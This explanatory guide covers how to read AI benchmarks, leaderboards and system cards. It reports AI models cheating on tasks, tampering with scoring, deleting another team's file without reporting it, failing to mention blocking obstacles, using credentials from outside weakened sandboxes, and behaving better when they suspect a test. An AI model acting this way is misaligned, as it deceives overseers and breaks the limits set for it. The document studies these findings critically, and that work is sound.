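### Selective reporting

Developers have many benchmarks to choose from. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. If two equally good models take 20 tests, each will come out ahead on about ten by chance. Each developer could then publish accurate scores for only the tests its model won.

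Meta and OpenAI launched new models on the same day in July 2026. ACTION Institute's *JobBench rankings provided by Radha Poovendran* records that Meta highlighted JobBench, a test of realistic professional tasks on which its Muse Spark 1.1 ranked first. OpenAI highlighted Agents' Last Exam, a different test of professional work, on which GPT-5.6 Sol set a record of 53.6. Someone who read only one announcement might conclude its model was the best at office work. The institute, which had helped create both tests, welcomed the attention as validation. The two headline scores can't settle which model was better because they come from different tests, though neither company necessarily hid a bad result.

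The easiest check is to compare the benchmarks reported at a model's launch with those from the developer's previous launch, and look up any that were dropped. Sometimes the developer has a good reason for dropping one, as when OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified and stopped using it.

### Saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that level, the researchers call the benchmark stagnated, because a better model could still score higher.

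Researchers compared the first- and fifth-placed models on each of 60 benchmarks and divided the gap between their scores by its standard error to get a ratio, R. The saturation index is e^(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. Twenty-nine benchmarks scored at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. They used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. If the top model scores 96% on a 400-question test and the fifth scores 93%, using all 400 questions gives a saturation index of 0.03, which counts as low. The researchers' method treats the test as if it had 20 questions, which raises the index to 0.84, or high. When they tried the real number of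 questions, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking from least to most saturated changed little. The claim that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated is therefore much less certain than the claim that some are more saturated than others.

Larger benchmarks were less saturated. Older ones tended to be more saturated, although the trend with age was not statistically significant on its own. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

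The top models now solve nearly every task in SWE-Bench Pro V2, so it can barely distinguish them. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solves 99.1%, a difference of two tasks. The benchmark can still help someone choose among cheaper models, since Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 87.2%. On a subset of 51 harder tasks, GPT-6 Astra solves 46 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solves 30, though Dan and colleagues found that the two tied on the remaining tasks.

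A high score may also mean that models have mastered the task. That helps anyone who needs the task done, but the score is then a poor basis for choosing between models. In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in the same week. Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, writes that the tiny differences in their headline scores "settled nothing" about which to use, and that people learned the real differences by using the models.

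### How much suspicion is reasonable?

Developers mostly seem to report their scores honestly. Epoch AI compared published scores on GPQA Diamond, a version of the difficult science test GPQA, with its own results for one model from each of eight developers. None of the differences was statistically significant. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The largest gap in a developer's favour was for Llama 4 Maverick, where Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch AI measured 67%.

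The comparison could detect only fairly large exaggerations. Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2 and 3.2 points, so a gap had to exceed roughly 4 to 6 points to count as significant. Mistral hadn't published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used a third-party figure that Mistral had endorsed. Of the other seven developers, six reported higher scores than Epoch AI found, by an average of 1.4 points. That could be chance or a slight bias in the developers' favour. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and the result may not hold for other benchmarks.

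Reproducing a published score does not rule out contamination, because a model that has memorised the questions will do well no matter who runs the test.

Accusations of contamination need good evidence too. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, distinguish three ways a model can get the answers to a test. The answers may be in its training data, the model may look them up during the test, or the test software may reveal them by mistake. The researchers checked all three for nine benchmark set-ups on one leaderboard, 27 cases in all. They could not rule out a leak in any of the cases, but they confirmed leaks in only four set-ups, all through the test software.

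Researchers looked for signs that GPT-4.1 had memorised SWE-bench Verified. They gave it descriptions of software faults and asked which files the programmers had changed to fix them. Its top three guesses included a correct file for 71% of 100 faults from SWE-bench Verified, and for 61% of 100 similar faults from the same projects that were not in SWE-bench. Memorisation could explain the gap, but so could chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to 23 points. Even a clear gap might have arisen because SWE-bench Verified's builders had picked well-written descriptions. The result doesn't rule out memorisation either, because a test with only 100 pairs could easily miss a real effect.

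Finding a benchmark's answers online shows only that a model could have been trained on them. A lower score on altered questions is stronger evidence that it was, provided the new questions are no harder. The evidence is most convincing when a model reproduces long passages of the test that weren't in its prompt, as ERNIE did.

### Checking a launch chart

In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Nick Heiner describes a familiar cycle in which a company announces impressive scores, sometimes on charts that exaggerate the gaps between scores, and users then find the model disappointing and accuse the company of benchmaxxing. Checking the chart for a few minutes can prevent some of that disappointment.

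1. Look for missing rivals. Compare the models on the chart with the leaders in an independent ranking, and look up any score that the chart leaves blank.

2. Look for missing benchmarks. Open the developer's previous launch announcement and note which tests have gone. Find out whether the developer gave a reason and whether anyone else has published the new model's score.

3. Read the numbers before looking at the bars. If the axis starts at 78%, a bar for 84% is three times as tall as one for 80%. On an axis that starts at zero, it is only 5% taller.

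4. Check the notes under the chart for unequal settings, which are especially likely if the developer ran its own model but copied its rivals' scores from their announcements.

5. Find out how old the test is, whether its answers are public and whether anyone has since corrected it. If the answers were online before the developer trained the model, look for a result on newer questions. If several models already score above 95%, look for a harder test.

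## What do independent rankings and trend lines add?

An independent ranker applies the same procedure to every developer's models, which avoids the unequal settings and hand-picked tests common in launch charts. Some rankings also track progress over several years, long after models have neared the maximum score on older benchmarks. But readers have to accept the ranker's choices about which tasks to include and how to combine the results.

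### Averages and common scales

The simplest way to combine tests is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0 of the company's Intelligence Index, which covers nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Within a category, the tests have different weights. FrontierCode 2.0, in which models change the code of open-source projects, counts for 15% of the index, and AutomationBench-AA, a test of routine jobs in business software, counts for 5%. A ten-point gain on FrontierCode 2.0 therefore raises a model's index by 1.5 points, compared with half a point for the same gain on AutomationBench-AA.

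Tests that Artificial Analysis lists as private make up 60% of the index's weight. Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose hidden grading rules seem to have reached Kimi K3.1 Pro, is not one of them. It counts for 10%, so a score inflated by 20 points would raise the index by 2 points.

No experiment can show that a ranking gives its categories the right weights. Suppose model A scores 80 in coding and 50 in each of the other three categories, while model B scores 58 in all four. With equal weights, B leads by 58 to 57.5. A software company that gave coding 40% of the weight and split the rest equally would put A ahead by 62 to 58.

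Vals AI, another testing company, concentrates on paid work in fields such as finance and software. According to its *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, Vals AI runs all its own evaluations and builds many of the benchmarks, some with private questions. It also publishes costs. In early October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the Vals Index with 68.90% at $15.68 per test, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.97% at $32.14. Many buyers would care more about Gemini's cost, about half of Claude's, than about its two-point lead, though prices change quickly.

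Average scores are a poor way to compare models that were tested on different benchmarks, and a model from 2023 shares few benchmarks with one from 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Suppose an old model and a middling one were both tested on benchmark A, and the middling one and a new one were both tested on benchmark B. The middling model's two scores help show how much harder B is, so all three models can be placed on one scale. Epoch AI does this with 41 benchmarks, and a model gets a higher index by doing well on the harder ones.

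### Votes between two answers

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one or declares a tie. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings used in chess. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

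1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

If A has a rating of 1,500 and B has 1,400, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to that power is 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64, so A should win 64% of the votes. If A led by only ten points, it should win about 51%, an advantage few users would notice.

Arena picks the set of ratings that best fits all the votes, so it can rank models that voters have never compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the formula gives A a 76% chance of beating C. This assumes that preferences follow a consistent order, which may not hold if A is better at poetry and C at code.

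Arena's voters pick the answer they like and may miss errors in a long technical reply. Arena can adjust for the style of an answer, but it can't make voters check the facts. It has published its ranking code, and *Arena-Rank*, published under the organisation's earlier name, LMArena, shows how anyone with a little programming knowledge can calculate ratings and confidence intervals from its public data.

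### How long a task can a model handle?

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI, expresses ability as a length of time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The time the model itself takes doesn't count, and is usually several times shorter.

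METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and times them, then runs the model six times on each task. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 120 minutes and b is 1. On a 120-minute task, t/h is 1 and the chance is 50%. On a 30-minute task, t/h is 0.25 and the chance is 80%. On an eight-hour task, t/h is 4 and the chance is 20%. Someone who needs a success rate of 80% should therefore think of this model as having a horizon of half an hour.

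The 50% chance of success at a model's horizon is an average across tasks, so the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5, which then had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people share screenshots of METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR's own account gives less support to that reading. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models do worse on messier work. The human completion times are also for someone new to the project, and an employee who already knows the code would often be faster.

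METR now has too few hard tasks to measure the strongest models reliably. The latest entry in its update log, dated 8 May 2026, adds an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warns that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." To locate the 50% point, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) counts 228 tasks, of which 31 are eight hours or longer. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, and the other 26 have estimated times. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, the interval ran from under 3 hours to over 12. METR also lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a published horizon, so the top of its chart is a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

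### How often do models cheat?

Rankings of behaviour need even more care than rankings of ability. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, compares 20 models by the share of runs in which they cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the model should respect. In one case, a model told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, without reporting it.

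The UK's AI Security Institute seems to have found the opposite when it tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The two results can both be right, because the institute tested earlier models on a different kind of task, and "cheated" in the headline means at least once. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs has about an 80% chance of cheating at least once in 200 independent runs. Gray Swan's figures are useful for comparing models on its scenarios, but they don't predict how often a model will cheat on someone else's work.

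### Reading a trend line

*The Epoch Brief* reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. At that rate, a five-point gain takes about four months.

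Comparing records further apart is safer than comparing two neighbouring ones. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on its release in June 2026. Five months at the usual pace would add about 6 points, for a record of roughly 168. Fable 5.2 is about 6 points above that, or some five months ahead of that pace. Hong soon reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, from a different developer, was level with it at the top of the index, which makes a fluke less likely.

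The scores are estimates. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, or about 3 points either way. If the scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, the five-point gap between them has a margin of error of about 4.6 points. The lead is probably real, but it could be less than one point or nearly ten.

Epoch AI says an index value on its own is "an abstract number", but two models can serve as reference points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores exactly 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores exactly 150. Neither score has an uncertainty interval, so Epoch AI probably fixed the scale at those points. Five index points is a quarter of the distance between them. How much a gap in the index affects scores on a benchmark depends on how hard the benchmark is. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 nano with an index of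 138.8 solved 8% of an early set of FrontierMath problems, and a version of GPT-5 mini with an index of 142.0 solved 19%. On a test where both models could solve nearly every problem, the same gap of about three points would have made almost no difference.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps in the way a thermometer does. One more point, or one more doubling, need not mean the same amount of improvement at the bottom of the scale as at the top. This seriously weakens claims that progress is "exponential" or "slowing down", because the shape of the curve depends partly on the units. For example, over much of the same period, the best models' scores rose in a straight line on Epoch AI's index and doubled repeatedly on METR's.

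The trend also depends on which tasks are in the test. When METR moved to version 1.1 of its measure in January 2026, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. METR switched its testing software at the same time, but found that this explained only a small part of the difference. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth from about 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold.

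Epoch AI's index can shift in a similar way, because adding a benchmark changes the evidence about every model that took it and about the difficulty of the other tests. Readers should therefore take all the points on a trend from one version of a ranking, downloaded on one day. If they compare this month's score with one from an old news story, they can't tell progress from revisions to the ranking.

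### What can bend a ranking

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a high rating on Arena. Software developer Simon Willison recounts on his blog that the model with that rating was not the one Meta released. Anyone who chose Llama 4 for its ranking therefore got a different model from the one ranked. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

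Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one entry. They combined data on about 2 million Arena votes and found that in the three months before the Llama 4 launch, Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models and Google had tested 10. Developers could see all the results and publish only the best.

A developer that has several versions of a model scored and keeps only the highest score gets an inflated rating, even if the versions are equally good, because each score contains some luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them.

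Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but the researchers objected to choosing the best of many noisy scores. The main disagreement is over how much this raises a model's score. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, private testing added 50 to 100 points, but Arena pointed out that those numbers depended on a spread the researchers had chosen. Arena estimates a boost of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. A rough calculation from the twin experiment falls between the two estimates. If 27 identical models had errors as large as those copies had (about 21 points either way, taken as 95% intervals), the best would score about 20 points too high on average. Under Arena's formula, a 20-point lead corresponds to a 53% win rate instead of 50%. That could move a model up several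 places where scores are close, but it couldn't make a weak model look like a leader.

Part of the gain from private testing is legitimate, since a developer may find a version that people really prefer. Unequal access to Arena's data is harder to defend. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. Training on such data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9% but helped little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result may not apply to human votes.

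Both sides had something at stake, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and Arena depends on developers to supply models. The two sides also disagreed about whether the private testing was secret. LMSYS (2024), the group behind Arena at the time, had published rules that covered unreleased models. But Arena promised in its reply to state explicitly that developers could test several versions, which suggests that the old wording hadn't made this clear.

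Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a developer that wants a rating at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Arena marks scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes come in, and it keeps a public list of the models it has retired. It also dropped a line that let developers choose a model's standing instructions, which was still in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* of April 2026. The new rules guard well against a repeat of the Llama 4 case. But developers may still test several versions privately and withdraw them without publishing the scores, so Arena has not adopted the researchers' main recommendation, to publish every result.

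Secrecy about funding caused the trouble at Epoch AI. Branford and Kraft recount that Epoch AI and OpenAI kept OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a record FrontierMath score, in December 2024. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. The later comparison on withheld problems gave no sign that OpenAI's access had helped its models, so Branford and Kraft go too far in concluding that such a deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". But readers in December 2024 couldn't have known to ask for that comparison. Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's funding and access, and states on its Capabilities Index page that Google DeepMind paid for the paper behind the method.

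Other rankers have ties to the companies they rank. Exa, Keenable, Parallel and Tavily sell web search tools and are partners in the Vals AI index that compares such tools. Vals AI says it runs the tests independently, with the same settings for everyone. METR receives free access and computing credit from several leading developers. Gray Swan has an independence policy, but its tracker also covers its own product, Cygnet, and its list of changes mentions a credit to Meta on the cheating test. These ties don't show that any score is wrong. A reader can look for a funding statement, check whether the ranker's partners do unusually well, and find out whether a company can withdraw a bad result.

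### When two rankings disagree

In early autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra held the record on Epoch AI's index. Artificial Analysis placed it five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. On the Vals Index, Gemini 4 Argon came first with 68.90%, while Fable 5.1 had 65.83% and Astra 63.13%.

Some disagreements between rankings disappear once you account for margins of error. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Opus 5 topped the Artificial Analysis index on its release in July 2026. Epoch AI scores it at 161.6, just below Fable 5 at 162.5. Each score has a margin of about 3 points, so the two models are tied on Epoch AI's figures, which therefore don't contradict Artificial Analysis.

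Others come from a choice about what to count, such as whether to accept Claude Opus 4.8's answers to questions that Fable 5 refused. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis recorded the older model answering in place of Fable 5 on roughly 8% of tasks, which is enough to change the order when the leaders are a few points apart.

If the gap is larger than the error and the rankers counted the same things, the models probably have different strengths. Vals AI's emphasis on finance and other office work could favour one model, while Epoch AI's mix of 41 benchmarks could favour another. A buyer should follow the ranking whose tasks look most like the job, and a journalist should name the ranking and the date instead of calling any model "the best". The rankings are more consistent about which companies lead. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had the three highest-placed models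 on the Vals Index when it listed only each company's best model, and they have held nearly all the records on Epoch AI's index since 2023.

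## How should a system card be read?

Outside rankings cover only what outsiders can test, so readers mostly depend on the developer's system card to learn how a model behaved before release or with its safeguards switched off.

A system card is the most informative public source on a model, but it is also a company's account of its own product. The employees who write it can read reasoning that customers never see, examine the model's internal workings and test versions that the company will never sell. They also choose which tests to describe and help decide whether the results are good enough for a release.

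In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested as an agent without production safeguards. This is a measured result that goes against the company's interest. Anthropic also concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is low. That is a judgement, and readers need the reasoning behind it before they give it much weight.

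### From model cards to system cards

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that developers attach a short document to each model they release. It would explain the model's purpose, the data used, and how well the model worked for different groups of people. One of their example cards was for a program that detects smiles in photographs, and it gave error rates by age and gender.

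That format suited models built for one task, but a general chatbot has many uses, and its risks include deliberate misuse and the model's own behaviour. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in 2023, and the documents have grown since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), health advice and factual errors. The two chapters on alignment and on how easily people can monitor the model take up about 50 pages.

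Some of the reasoning behind a system card's conclusions may be in another document. The Opus 5.5 card rates misalignment risk as low and refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, for the argument. That report divides the argument into claims, gives a degree of confidence for each, and lists ways the argument could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

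### What developers must publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that covers its intended uses and any restrictions on them, and they can include this report in the system card. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. These larger developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The act allows redactions, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, but the developer must describe and justify them. It doesn't prescribe any particular test or pass mark.

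New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought its publication rules close to California's. Both laws also require developers to report serious incidents to the state.

Under the European Union's rules, regulators get more of the information than the public does. The AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data since 2 August 2025, though they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The act's code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter send a full risk report on each model to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

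Enforcement is at an early stage. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. In California, only the attorney general can bring a case, and penalties can reach $1 million per violation. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework. The dispute shows that the law can give a company's published promises some force, but that vague wording in a framework can make a breach hard to establish.

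### Working through one result

Few people need to read a whole system card. For any result that matters to them, they should look for the claim, the test behind it, the number of trials, and the version of the model tested. They should also check how testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, what threshold applied and who set it, what has changed since the previous card, and what the card leaves out.

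*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what a model can reach. Anthropic counted how often each model used credentials (such as passwords or access keys) or files from outside the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%.

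The headline claim is that the new model breaks out of sandboxes less. That is plainly true compared with Mythos 5, which came out in June 2026. Even if Anthropic had run only 100 scenarios per model, the gap of about 36 points would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are effectively tied. They differ by only 0.2 points, and Anthropic would need roughly 60,000 independent scenarios per model for a gap that small to exceed its margin of error.

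These three figures leave out Mythos 5.1, the new model's direct predecessor. Most of the improvement had happened by 22 September, when Anthropic published the Opus 5.5 card, so the figures give little reason to credit the November release for it.

The test results also don't show how often the model would reach outside its limits in ordinary use. Anthropic built the scenarios to give the model a way around those limits, and most everyday tasks don't. If one task in 1,000 offered a similar opening, and the model took it 3.1% of the time as it did in the test, it would reach outside its limits in about 31 tasks per million. The one in 1,000 is invented, and changing it would change the estimate in proportion. A business could get a better estimate by checking how often its own set-up leaves credentials within a model's reach. The 3.1% is most useful as a warning that a weak sandbox still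 needs fixing, because the model will sometimes take advantage of it.

### Which version did the company test?

A card may describe several versions of a model under one name. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards. According to Pogorelec, Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable blocks, and Opus 5 answers the biology requests it blocks. A result for Mythos in these areas therefore doesn't describe what a Fable customer gets.

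The model used for comparison may also differ from the version on sale. Anthropic gave its models 1,829 known software flaws to rediscover. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. That is a fair comparison of capability, but a customer using Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on might do worse. Readers should also check whether a company or newspaper gives the gap in percentage points or in relative terms. Here it is 8.3 percentage points or 10.2% in relative terms, and both mean about 150 more flaws.

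Outside tests quoted in a card may have been run on an earlier version of the model than the one released. METR (2026) based its contribution to the Mythos 5.2 card on observations from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, and describes the version it tested as an early snapshot. Developers often continue training after such tests, so a reader should look for a statement of what changed.

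Elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, matters most when a company says that a model can't do something dangerous. To measure Opus 5.5's ability to run covert influence campaigns, Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" variant, which had less safety training and so was less likely to refuse. An ordinary version might have scored low only because it refused. For claims about what a model tends to do, readers should check whether it was tested in the settings that customers use.

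A system card can change after it is published, so anyone quoting one should check its list of changes and note the date of the version they used. In June, two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the setting at which Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business task. The setting was "high effort", not "max effort", which shows that more effort doesn't always produce a better score. Anthropic also replaced the name "Mythos" with "Fable" on figures in three sections.

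### Who decides what counts as dangerous?

Someone has to set an acceptable rate before a result of 3.1% can count as a pass or a failure. For the largest risks, developers set thresholds in their own safety frameworks and then decide whether their models have crossed them.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long commentary on the card, quotes results from an exercise in which people used the model on difficult scientific problems. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it, and in another, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility,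 and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

The samples are small, so the 81% figure (13 out of 16) has a margin of error of about 19 points. It is also based on participants' beliefs about what they could have done. A comparison group working without the model would have given stronger evidence of the model's effect. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but fairly asks what number would have changed it. If a company doesn't say in advance what result would cross a threshold, it can keep judging new models to be below the threshold even if each is a little more capable than the last.

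There is a sharper dispute over Anthropic's threshold for models that greatly speed up AI development. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed this threshold, and gave as one reason that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. METR later estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Because of that estimate, Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either. METR's central estimate is just below a doubling, but its range extends well above it, so the evidence doesn't settle the dispute. By August 2026, Anthropic had also revised this threshold and the one for new biological and chemical weapons. A company can have good reasons to rewrite a badly drawn threshold, but readers should find the old wording and check whether the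 new model would have crossed it.

OpenAI also sets its own risk levels. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated Astra "High" for the ability to improve AI systems and placed GPT-6.2 Sol, its cheaper companion, below that level. It rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry. The GPT-6.2 system card separates the tests OpenAI used to assess each level from "additional informational assessments". A reader who wants to challenge a rating can focus on the first group, because only those tests were supposed to decide it.

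### What has changed, and what is missing?

Comparing a card with the previous one is often quicker than reading it from the beginning. The GPT-6.2 card has a section called "Blocker Deception", while the alignment chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card, published ten weeks earlier, has no section with that title, though it covers deception about coding work and a broken search tool. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* explains the concern, which is that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work.

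Someone who read only that the models were about as well aligned as before would miss a change that affects anyone who relies on the models' reports. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding product, substantially reduced the omissions, but a business that uses the model through the API may need to write and test similar instructions.

Missing information is harder to spot. Anthropic reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and that its safeguards are just as robust. The drop in blocks doesn't establish that the safeguards are as robust, because the count would fall if the filter blocked fewer harmless requests or if it let more harmful ones through. A reader should look for the share of harmful requests that each version blocked.

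### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It makes good results weaker evidence, because the model may behave better in the test than it would elsewhere. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could appear harmless in testing and act differently after release. A model may also behave better in tests without intending to deceive, if it learned in training that certain situations are tests and that graders reward caution in them.

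The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it. An earlier study for the institute, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), examined whether models tend to distinguish tests from real use and how well they can do so. A model may be able to tell the two apart when asked but seldom raise the question itself.

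Anthropic's figure is lower because it measures something narrower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how the company got it. Researchers use tools that reveal some of what a model represents internally, and an AI judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

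If the judge is right, the 43% is in some ways more worrying than the 96%, because it includes only cases in which awareness affected what the model did. But cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Awareness could even make a model look worse than it is, if the model treats an obviously artificial scenario as a game and breaks rules it would respect elsewhere.

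This could matter a lot for the sandbox result. Suppose Mythos 5.2 also suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios. If suspicion made no difference, it would have reached outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios whether it was suspicious or not. If it never did so when suspicious, all the cases must have come from the other 4% of scenarios, and its rate there would be 3.1 ÷ 4, or 77.5%. The 77.5% is an extreme, not an estimate, and the 96% comes from a different test. But the 3.1% average is consistent with a rate of either 3.1% or 77.5% when the model doesn't suspect a test.

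There is some direct evidence that awareness of being tested can change what this model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut and sometimes added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

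The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice chose the wording change that had seemed most revealing in earlier work, so the effect may differ in size on other tasks. Fable 5.2 also cheated less than Fable 5.1 without the added line, which could mean that it had really improved or that it had already guessed. Some transcripts were less reassuring when read closely. Fable 5.2 had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and peralice at first mistook the grader's correct verdict of cheating for a bug.

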